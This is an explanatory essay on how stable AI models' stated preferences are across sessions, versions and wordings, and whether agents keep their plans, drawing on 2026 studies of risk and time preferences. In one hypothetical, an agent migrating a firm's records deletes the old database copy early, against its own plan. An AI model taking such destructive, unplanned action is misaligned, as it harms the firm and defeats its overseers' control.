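# Stable Preferences and Kept Plans: Two Kinds of Consistency Over Time in AI Systems

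## Asking the same question twice, and keeping a plan

An AI system can be consistent over time in two ways, and it can have either kind of consistency without the other. It has stable stated preferences if it picks the same option whenever someone gives it the same choice, whether in another conversation or after an update. It is dynamically consistent, a term from economics, if it ranks its options for a later time the same way in advance as it does when that time arrives, provided nothing relevant has changed.

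Suppose someone asks a language model every Monday whether it would take $100 in four weeks or $110 in five, and every Monday it chooses the $110. One of these offers turns out to be real. Four weeks after answering, the model can take the $100 immediately or wait another week for the $110, and it takes the $100. When asked the usual question that same Monday, it again chooses $110 in five weeks over $100 in four.

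The weekly answers all agree, so a tester who compared them would give the model a perfect score for consistency, even though it broke its plan. The weekly question always concerns money at least four weeks away, while the choice on payday concerns money available immediately, which nobody had asked about.

The model here is invented, and whether real models behave this way is an empirical question, but people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes agents who prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close, because of how steeply they discount the near future. In one of its examples, a person always plans to save for retirement but never does, because at each chance to save they prefer one more small indulgence first.

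### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The software adds the token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text.

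A model's choice is a piece of the text it outputs. In a multiple-choice question, it may be a single letter. When the model works as an agent, using software tools in a loop, it may be a command that a payment program carries out. Answering "I would wait" and taking the $100 are therefore the same kind of event inside the model. They differ in the text that came before and in what happens to the output afterwards.

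The random draw is called sampling, and it is the main reason one prompt can produce different answers. If a model puts 80% of the probability on "$110" and 20% on "$100", it will pick $110 in about four of every five runs, and a tester who runs it once has a one-in-five chance of seeing $100. OpenAI tells developers in its guide *Prompt engineering* that its models' output is non-deterministic. The model in the Monday example must have nearly all its probability on $110, or it would have chosen $100 on a few of the Mondays. It must also have nearly all its probability on $100 when payday comes, because otherwise the broken plan might be just an unlucky draw.

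A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can stray from the most likely token. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, explains that a low value widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high value narrows it. If one token is favored over another by four to one at the neutral setting of 1, a temperature of 0.5 makes the odds sixteen to one, and a temperature of 2 makes them two to one. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same text.

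In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same question. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that designers add on purpose, through sampling, from randomness in the computing system, which remains at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the second kind to the way servers group requests. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it adds, the order slightly affects the total. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may then differ.

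Testers cannot always set the temperature to zero. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and a request that includes it now returns an error, according to the company's page *Model deprecations*. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) points out that temperature zero, which makes answers most repeatable, may also be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use. A tester who wants to know what users will see has to ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

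### Sessions and versions

A session is one run of a model, which starts with no memory of earlier runs unless someone gives it a record of them. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, wrote of its agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The model's weights, the numbers set in training that it uses to compute probabilities, also do not change while it answers. So asking a question one Monday leaves no trace in the model the next Monday. In this respect, the weekly test is cleaner for a model than for a person, who may repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

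Engineers also use the word "session" differently. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a session is the stored log of everything that happened in a piece of work. After a crash, a new process can fetch the log and resume from the last event. A run that resumes from a complete log has a record of everything that came before, so for questions of consistency it is a continuation of the old run, whatever the product's documentation calls it.

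A version is one release of a model, with its own trained weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to a fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new identifier. For some older Claude models, however, the company also offered shorthand names that point to the latest snapshot, so answers collected months apart under the same name may come from different weights. The software around a model, such as the software that routes requests or screens them for safety, can also change while the weights stay the same, with small effects on behaviour.

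Model versions do not last long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier is dated September 2025, stopped accepting requests on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

### The plan as a tree

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, each point where the agent must choose is a decision node, and the branches leaving it are the options there. Some branches end in an outcome, and others lead to another node.

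The $100 example has two nodes. At the first, in week zero, the model can settle for the $100, which arrives in week four, or hold out for the $110. If it settles, it has no further choice to make. If it holds out, it reaches a second node in week four, where it can still take the $100 immediately or wait another week for the $110.

A plan is a choice made in advance of what to do at each later node. In its week zero answer, the model plans to hold out now and pass up the $100 in week four. It holds out, but then takes the $100 in week four. The payment record alone cannot show that the model broke its plan, because two of the three endings pay $100 in week four, and a model that had settled for the $100 at the start would leave the same record. An observer needs to know both what the model planned and what it did.

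The usual example, Ulysses and the sirens, has the same structure. As he sails home, Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, which leaves him no further choice, or he can sail unrestrained and face a second choice between continuing home and staying on the sirens' island. He would most like to sail unrestrained and then continue home, but he predicts that he would not carry out that plan, so he chooses the mast.

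Departing from a plan is sometimes reasonable. If the payer goes bankrupt in week three and the $110 looks doubtful, taking the $100 is sensible. Dynamic consistency concerns cases without such news, where the options in week four are exactly those the model expected in week zero.

### What "later" can mean

A person who makes a plan in March can act on it in April because they remember it, but a language model has no such memory by default. The weights of a given version don't change over time, so the model's behavior in week four can differ from week zero only because of the text it receives, the infrastructure around it, or a change of version. Someone who says that a system "later" did the same thing, or something different, may be describing any of four situations.

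The simplest test uses a new session without memory. The tester asks the same version the same question again and checks whether the answers match. This comparison measures session stability, which psychologists have long called test-retest reliability. They have several measures of agreement for it. The tester can also give a session without memory the payday choice itself, $100 today or $110 next week. If it takes the $100, its choice conflicts with what an earlier session planned, which is useful to know about the version as a whole. But the later session had no plan to keep, because nothing in its text mentioned one.

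"Later" can also mean a later step in the same transcript. When the $100 falls due during a long exchange or task, the model's earlier answer, "wait for the $110", is still in the text. This is the most direct test of dynamic consistency, since one run contains both the plan and the node. It is a bad way to measure stable preferences, however. As Lin observes, the model computes later replies partly from its earlier ones, which push it towards agreement with itself. A first answer that came from some accident of wording can then affect the rest of the conversation. Researchers measuring session stability therefore have to keep the earlier answer out of the context, though they will usually want it there when testing whether a model keeps its plans.

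Many long tasks fall in between, in a session that is given notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hours of work can overflow it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two common remedies. In compaction, the model summarises the history so far and continues from the summary in a new window. In note-taking, it writes to files outside the window and reads them back after a reset. Dynamic consistency is again the property to compare, but the result now depends on the notes as well as the model. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. If the plan to "let the $100 go by" is lost this way, the model reaches payday without it, and taking the money is weak evidence of whether the model would have kept the plan.

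The notes may even change between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions on a schedule and reorganises what an agent has stored, with or without a human checking the edits. The notes an agent reads on payday may therefore differ from those it wrote in week zero. If an agent in such a system breaks its plan, a tester should check the notes first.

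Last, "later" can mean a new version. Version stability compares the answers of successive versions to the same question, each in a fresh session. A new version can also inherit a decision that an earlier one planned. Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had planned on 5 November 2026 to wait for the $110. By 3 December, when the $100 fell due, the model had been out of service for three days, and the decision would have passed to its replacement, most likely Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor that Anthropic recommends. If the new model took the $100, there would be two possible explanations. The update might have changed the preference, or both versions might prefer to wait when the payments are weeks away but take the $100 when it is due. Putting the original four-week question to the new model helps to distinguish these. If it also answers that it would wait, the update has not changed that preference,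 and the switch on payday needs another explanation.

### Why a user needs both

A company tests a model before using it, but its customers then use the model in new sessions that nobody has examined. The test results apply to these sessions only to the extent that the model's answers repeat from one session to the next. Version stability affects how long the results stay valid, and Anthropic advises developers to try their applications on newer models well before the old one is retired.

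Delegation requires an agent to keep to its plan. Suppose a firm has an agent move its records to a new database, and the agent plans to keep the old copy until a week of checks has passed. On the third day, with no new information and the checks still running, it deletes the old copy. Before the job began, the same model had answered in every fresh session that the old copy should stay for the full week. The firm could have collected a thousand of those answers without learning what the agent would do on the third day, when it was doing the job and could delete the copy.

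## What it means for stated preferences to be stable

A firm that asks a model the same question in a thousand fresh sessions learns how stable the answer is for that wording and that version, but not whether it would change if the question were phrased differently or put to the next version. A model's answers can be stable in one of these comparisons and unstable in another.

### Sessions, versions and wordings

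Session stability is agreement between the answers one version gives to the same question in different sessions, and version stability is agreement between the answers successive versions give to the same question. Rewording stability is agreement between the answers one version gives to differently worded questions with the same content. Psychologists call rewording stability parallel-forms reliability, after the practice of writing a test in two equivalent forms. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) call agreement between sessions "sampling stability" and agreement between wordings "perturbation stability".

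All three comparisons use separate sessions, so random variation between sessions affects all of them. Suppose a model picks $110 over $100 in 80% of runs, both before and after an update. If a tester asks each version once, the two answers will often differ even though the update changed nothing. To avoid mistaking this variation for a change in preference, the tester can run the question many times on each version and compare the choice probabilities, meaning the share of runs in which each version picks $110. The same method works for comparing two wordings.

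It is hard to decide which rewordings of a question keep its content the same. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 37 variants of a question about a gamble that keep its information intact, for example by changing "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times". They wrote another 31 that add a sentence which, in their view, a genuine preference should ignore, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. These additions are more debatable, since a sensible person might choose more cautiously if an adviser were going to check. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing wordings that should produce the same ranking of two films, which one a model "prefers" and which it "likes more", with one that should produce a different ranking, how well each film suits an audience.

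A model can give the same answer in every session and still change it when the question is reworded. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) treats this combination as a sign of sensitivity to framing. Lin cites the example of Oh and Demberg, who changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and reversed many of the moral preferences that models had shown in an earlier study.

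Session stability can also be hard to distinguish from version stability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers collected in June and August under the same model identifier. One component of the measured bias halved, while a related one did not change. The model used its extended thinking mode in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in the later configuration. The weights were the same, but the provider had apparently changed the systems around them. Testers who compare sessions months apart should therefore record the dates as well as the identifier.

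### How often two runs agree

Let p be the probability that a model picks the $110 in any one run. Two separate runs both pick the $110 with probability p × p, and both pick the $100 with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that they agree is the sum:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. At p = 0.5 it gives its lowest value, 0.5, so a model that chooses by coin toss still agrees with itself half the time. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* reports the raw share of matching choices when researchers repeated questions after three to four weeks, without correcting for chance. For a two-way choice, a raw score of 68% is closer to the coin toss than to perfect agreement, and it becomes 0.36 if we rescale so that the coin toss scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

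Over a whole questionnaire, a general habit can also produce agreement. Imagine a model that picks the later payment in 90% of runs, whatever the amounts. Two runs agree on 82% of questions. A second model picks the later payment 90% of the time on half the questions and the earlier payment 90% of the time on the other half, and its runs also agree on 82%. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, separates the two:

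kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would remain after shuffling each run's answers among the questions. It is 0.82 for the first model, which gives a kappa of zero, and 0.5 for the second, which gives a kappa of 0.64. So only the second model's answers depend on the question.

Kappa is undefined when a model gives the same answer to every question in every run, because expected agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. It also doesn't help with a single question, because shuffling the answers changes nothing. In that case, the tester does best to report p.

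### The scores behind a choice

Before the software draws a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the standard rule for turning these scores into probabilities is equivalent to a random utility model, which economists use to describe human choices. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment. For a language model, the logit plays the part of the fixed value, and the temperature sets the size of the disturbance:

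total for an option = logit + τ × random draw

Here τ is the temperature, and the draws come independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The difference between two such draws follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If only two answers are possible, the probability of picking the first is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. Some values, with the agreement they imply:

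| Score gap Δ | p at τ = 1 | Agreement at τ = 1 | p at τ = 0.25 | Agreement at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.599 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.910 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

In the middle row, the model's scores are the same at both temperatures. A tester would find almost perfect session stability at the lower temperature but frequent contradictions at the neutral one, so near-perfect agreement can come from a decoding setting. At a temperature of zero, even a score gap of 0.001 produces the same answer every time, apart from the rounding effects described earlier. The answer then shows which option scored higher, but not by how much.

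The rows also show that instability appears mainly near indifference, where the two scores are almost equal. Nearly any model will look stable on a questionnaire that offers a choice between $100 today and $500 tomorrow. Results from two questionnaires are comparable only if the scores of the options are about equally close in both.

Anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. For a model behind a company's interface, a tester often has to estimate p by counting answers, which gives only the ratio Δ/τ. Buchanan and Foster also found that models differ greatly in how far a given advantage moves the scores. One extra percentage point of return, after allowing for risk, widened the gap by about 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 (31B) and about 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B). On their estimates, at the neutral temperature, Gemma would choose an investment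 that was five points better in more than 99.9% of runs, and Llama would choose it in about 55%. Llama would therefore look far less stable, even though both models rank the better investment first.

The formula describes a choice the model makes in a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the gap at the final answer depends on that reasoning, which varies from run to run. The overall choice probability is then an average over possible chains of reasoning, so a tester has to estimate it by repeating the whole run.

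### What moves the scores

Any pair of scores fits the formula, even scores unrelated to the value of the options. To call the result a preference, one has to show that the scores depend on the content of the options and not on how they are presented. Buchanan and Foster tested this by having twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk.

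When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. Their rankings were also largely free of cycles, in which a model ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Between 86% and 100% of the three-way comparisons that could reveal a cycle were consistent.

The models did much worse when the presentation changed. In one test, options A and B were the same investment, so each label should have received half the probability. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means one label received all the probability. In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two. This should not have changed the odds between the original two, but average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, on a scale where a single comparison scores 0.5 if the odds change threefold.

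Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias between identical investments does no harm, since the buyer gets the same thing either way. It starts to matter when the options differ slightly. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs matched to be about equally attractive. Order therefore has the most influence in close calls, as random variation does.

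Rewording the instructions also changed how strongly some models avoided risk. Buchanan and Foster summarise risk aversion with a single number that is higher for more cautious models. For Ministral 3 (8B), it was 0.011 with the original wording and 0.004 with either of two alternatives. For Gemma 4, it stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. But Gemma 4 had one of the worst scores for identical investments, so a model can pass one test of presentation and fail another.

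### Measuring answers on a scale

A yes-or-no comparison can miss sizable changes in a model's preferences. Suppose a model will wait the extra week for anything above $103 in one session and anything above $108 in another. It picks $110 over $100 in both, so it appears perfectly stable on the weekly question from the opening example. The tester would learn more by raising the later payment a dollar at a time and noting the amount at which the model starts to wait. The spread of this switching point over repeated tests measures session stability in dollars.

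For gambles, the corresponding quantity is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 points, worth 10 on average, and sure amounts from 5 to 15 points. They repeated each offer 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which a model was equally likely to take either option. A cautious model accepts a low sure amount, so its certainty equivalent is low. The offers rise in whole points, so a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

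Their measure of session stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a larger number means a less stable model. The paper's text mistakenly calls Claude Opus 5 more stable than three other models because its figure is the highest. For rewording, they report the largest difference in certainty equivalent between any two versions of the question. Adding variants can widen this range but never narrow it, so for the two large sets of rewritten prompts they also report the range for the 80% of results that vary least.

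A rank correlation measures how similarly two versions of a model order the items they have rated. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's version subtracts the number of pairs ordered differently from the number ordered the same way, then divides by the total number of pairs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two successive Claude Sonnet versions acted as judges, and the resulting rankings put about 5 of 45 pairs in opposite orders. The correlation is therefore (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78.

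A rank correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects all items alike. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 reviewed the same 57 research papers. The percentile ranks from the two versions correlated at 0.73, yet the share of papers rated worth accepting differed by 44 percentage points. The study measured judgements of quality, but the same could happen with preferences. A new version might rank a hundred delayed payments in the old order and still require twice as much compensation for waiting, so a comparison of versions should report the level as well as the order. It should also report how closely repeated runs of each version agree. In Guo's study, two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 for one version and 0.94 for the other, so some of the gap between 0.73 and 1 is ordinary variation between runs.

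Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that the test itself may cause a difference in scores between versions. If an update makes a model more likely to pick the first option listed, its measured patience can change even if its view of the payments hasn't. Presenting the options in both orders guards against this error.

### Why the human statistic does not carry over

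Psychologists usually measure a personality test's retest reliability by testing many people twice. A figure such as 0.8 reflects how well the test tells those people apart. A common form, the intraclass correlation, divides the variance between people by the total variance, which also includes each person's variation from one occasion to the next. With a single model, there is no variance between subjects to use as the numerator.

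Testing several models supplies the missing variance, but reliability then depends on which models the researcher picked. Suppose three models have average certainty equivalents of 9.4, 9.5 and 9.6, and each varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance between models is 0.01 and the variance within each is 0.09, which gives a reliability of 0.10. If the models instead averaged 7, 9.5 and 12, reliability would be 0.99, even though each model would vary just as much between sessions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports intraclass correlations and also how far apart two runs of the same model are, which a researcher can interpret without a comparison group.

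*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which researchers treat one model as a population. They give it many different prompts, often with different characters to play, and treat the responses as if they came from different people. This can show whether a questionnaire distinguishes the characters consistently, but not whether the model would give a user the same answer tomorrow. To test that, researchers have to treat the model as an individual and report how much its own answers vary. A thousand runs of one prompt then give a precise estimate of one choice probability, but they sample only one wording and one model.

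### Stable answers that may not be preferences

Lin explains that a measurement can be repeatable and still give us little information, using the example of a clinical thermometer that shows its highest reading every time it is put in boiling water. Some models' answers are repeatable in a similar way.

If a model always picks option A and the tester always lists the $110 first, the model chooses the $110 in every session and gets perfect scores for session stability and agreement. When the tester swaps the order, it chooses the $100 every time. Its answers show that it prefers the first position, but they don't show a preference between the payments. Ye and colleagues describe a study of political opinions in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favoured the answer labelled "A". After the researchers corrected for this, the answers were uniformly random.

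A position bias can also hide a real preference. Suppose being listed first, as option A, adds 1 to an option's score, and the $110 has an advantage of 0.4 over the $100. Option A leads by 1.4 when the $110 is listed first and by 0.6 when the $100 is, so at temperature zero the model picks A both times. Buchanan and Foster recover the preference by taking half the difference between the two leads, (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4, which removes the effect of position as long as it is the same in both orders. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) runs the same kind of swap on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, and also changes the labels from a and b to x and y.

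A model that always refuses to choose behaves in a perfectly repeatable way, but it never picks either payment, so it has no stated preference between them to be stable or unstable. Buchanan and Foster make a similar distinction. They count answers outside the menu as failures to rank the options and exclude them when estimating preferences from sampled choices. The excluded share still needs to be reported, because if a model refuses 98 times in 100 and picks the $110 twice, its valid answers agree perfectly but there are only two of them.

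Refusals carry information about the model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* finds that the pattern of questions a model leaves unanswered is reproducible enough to help identify the model. Mikaelson and colleagues connect Claude Opus 5.5's very high refusal rate with extreme risk aversion. This reading is questionable because a cautious agent would take the sure amount, while a model that refuses takes neither option. In a real task, though, refusing has consequences. If the $110 arrives automatically unless the model claims the $100, refusing on payday has the same result as waiting.

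A model can be stable at 50/50. Its individual answers agree only half the time, but the probability of each choice may be the same in every batch of sessions, in the next version and under every wording. Stable indifference would look like this, but so would a model that always answers A, if the tester shuffles the order of the options and records only which payment was chosen. The tester can rule that out by checking the results for each order separately.

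The tester can then improve one option. If the model splits evenly between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five, raising the later payment to $108 should increase the share of runs in which it waits. If it still splits evenly at $200, the amounts don't affect its answer. The tester can't detect any preference about the money with this question, and it would be a mistake to call the model indifferent.

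An even split can also arise when a model applies one rule in half its runs and a conflicting rule in the other half. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect something like this happens in scenarios where the worse outcome is just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, and the prompt does not settle whether to maximise it or to be careful. In three such cases, small changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale. In three matched cases where a low result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, it moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. They think the stated consequence leaves only one defensible rule, which the model then applies every time.

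Calculation may also explain why many recent models give steady answers. Mikaelson and colleagues propose that these models increasingly work out the expected value of each option and choose the higher one, which gives the same result however someone words the question. A user could rely on such answers for as long as the model keeps calculating. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost perfectly steady and neutral towards risk when playing for points, became more cautious as the researchers raised the stakes in dollars. Instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average, it would accept a sure amount about 8% lower.

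## How stable language models' choices are across sessions and versions

Recent language models usually repeat their answer when given the same simple choice again, but a new version of a model often answers differently from the old one. Answers have become more stable across sessions over the past few years. Stability across versions is harder to judge, partly because the updates that made answers steadier also seem to have changed them.

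### One gamble, many runs

Mikaelson and colleagues measured both with the gamble described earlier, in which a model chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 points or nothing. They used eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 points, and a temperature of 1. The table shows how many points the certainty equivalent moved for four frontier models from 2026. A larger number means a less stable model.

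| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The first row gives standard deviations and the others give largest differences, with the 80% range for wording and added sentences.

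Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in every row. Its spread between runs is about nine times that of Grok 4.6, the next highest, but still less than a third of the one-point step between neighbouring offers. A model that varies this little will rarely change its answer to an offer several points from its switching point. Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted much more, by almost a point and a half, depending on whether it saw all the offers in one conversation or each in its own.

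Because the offers rise in whole points, a zero in the table rules out only a shift big enough to change the answer to one of the eleven offers. If the estimate is 9.5, the true switching point could be 9.1 or 9.9. In a related set of choices, the 95% interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 9.50 ran from 9.02 to 9.98.

The figures for repeated runs come from a simulation, not a later retest. The researchers took the share of answers that chose the sure option at each offer, simulated 2,000 new batches of answers from those shares, and calculated how much the certainty equivalent varied. This gives a reasonable estimate of random variation at one time, but it can't show whether the model would answer the same way a month later.

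### Steadier answers that moved

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the same gamble to fifteen OpenAI models, in three sizes (nano, mini and full) from each of five generations: GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. At every size, answers varied less between runs with each new generation, except from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6 mini. The effect of order and format also shrank, though less regularly in the two smaller sizes. Within a generation, the larger models were more consistent.

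The answers themselves changed over the same generations. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Going by these averages, GPT-4.1 would accept a sure 8 or 9 points, while GPT-5.1 would turn down either amount and gamble. GPT-5.6 would make the same choices as GPT-5.1 for any whole number of points, because no whole number lies between 9.29 and 9.49.

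A firm could find that GPT-4.1 usually took the 8 points, switch to GPT-5.1, and find that the new model usually gambled. Repeatedly testing either version alone would not have revealed this difference. Comparing them on all eleven offers would also have seemed reassuring, since they agree on nine (82%). They disagree only on close choices, where a user has most reason to want to know the model's preference.

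The smaller models' certainty equivalents changed more. GPT-4 mini's was 7.23 and GPT-4.1 mini's was 10.02, so a single update reversed the choice between the gamble and a sure 8, 9 or 10. The nano models started at 8.97, fell to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, and then rose again. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a point of risk neutrality.

### Why the answers became steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models increasingly calculate expected value. This would explain both the steadier answers and the change in risk attitude, since the calculation gives a risk-neutral result for this gamble.

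The early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount. Later models needed less of this help.

The researchers also examined how older and newer models explained their choices in realistic scenarios, such as managing a pension fund. They had two other models classify 13,538 answers that went against expected value. Every model except GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.6 stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong, so inability to calculate was not the main problem. Older models more often calculated the expected value and then chose against it because of the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story altogether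 rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

The models' choices show the same trend as their written explanations, which Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what determined those choices. The scenario noticeably shifted Claude Sonnet 4's certainty equivalent in 11 of the conditions tested and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It did so in at most one condition for each of their successors.

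If this account is right, versions should agree more as they converge on the same calculation, at least on questions that a calculation can settle. Claude Opus is an exception so far. Opus 5 often works out the expected value and then decides on other grounds, such as a pension fund's duty to its members. Opus 5 answered all 17,750 calls, but Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Opus 5.5 refused every call in which it was deciding about its own points. On a question about how many decisions an AI system may make without review, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

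These refusals came as a code from a safety filter, with no reason attached, so the filter may have caused them rather than any change in how the model weighs risk. Either way, a customer who had relied on Opus 5's answers would have lost them.

### Patience in two versions of Claude Sonnet

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) directly tested the opening example's choice between money sooner and more money later. They asked models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the later amount in small steps and asked each question 20 times, swapping the options in half of the runs. For each model, they then estimated the annual interest rate that best fitted all its choices.

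They also report a reliability score, which is 1 minus the average distance between the model's choices and those that the best-fitting rate would predict. For a simplified example, suppose the only delay is one year and the later payments run from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. A model always takes the $100 when the later payment is $105 or less, always waits when it is $109 or more, and splits evenly at $106, $107 and $108. The best-fitting rate's predictions are off by 0.5 at each of those three amounts and match the model's choices at the other 17. The average distance is therefore 1.5/20, or 0.075, and the reliability is 0.925.

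Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its choices fitted an annual discount rate of 6.8% with a reliability of 0.91, compared with 11.4% and 0.80 for the older model. If each model followed its rate exactly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would choose $109 in a year over $100 now, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take the $100. Both models chose correctly at least 97% of the time when the prompt told them which interest rate the user wanted, so poor arithmetic does not explain the older model's lower reliability.

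Not every update had this effect. Claude 4 Sonnet, released between the two, already had a rate of 6.9%, so patience barely changed from there to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the rate instead rose from 5.4% to 11.3%, and reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Across all sixteen models, though, reliability tended to rise with release date, which accounts for about half of the variation in reliability scores (R² = 0.52).

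A model could give the same answer in all 20 runs of every question and still lose points on this reliability score if it demanded a higher annual rate for waiting a month than for waiting five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately, but its overall score was lower, partly because it was especially impatient over one month. The rise in reliability therefore shows that newer models' choices fit a single interest rate better. Less random variation probably explains part of this improvement, but the score doesn't show how much.

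Fish and colleagues found a clearer exception to the trend in a different test, where a model assigned work to employees and had to balance company revenue against equal pay. Each model did this once for each of 18 randomly generated sets of tasks, and the researchers scored each result from 0 (equality) to 1 (revenue). Reliability here is 1 minus the standard deviation of those scores. Claude 4.1 Opus had a reliability of only 0.65, because all its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. It seems to have settled on equality in some runs and revenue in the others. Differences between the sets of tasks can't fully explain this, since GPT-4.1 had a reliability of 0.99 on the same 18 sets.

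When told to pursue a single goal, Claude 4.1 Opus had a competency score of 0.97 and GPT-5 had 0.98. GPT-5 was also among the less reliable models, with a reliability of 0.77. Capable models can evidently still vary a lot when the instructions don't specify which goal matters more. The next Opus model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a reliability of 0.98.

### Does reasoning make answers more repeatable?

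The evidence so far might suggest that a model will repeat itself more if it reasons before it answers. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, found the opposite for opinions. They gave ten models a questionnaire on 20 topics, including free speech, immigration and lifestyle, and asked each question five times. A typical question offers five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, as well as the option to refuse. The score for a question is

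reliability = 1 − average over all pairs of runs of (distance between the two answers / 2)

If a model answers "agree" four times and "disagree" once, four of the ten pairs of answers have a distance of 1, and the other six have a distance of 0. Halving each distance and averaging over all ten pairs gives 0.2, which is subtracted from 1 to give a reliability of 0.8.

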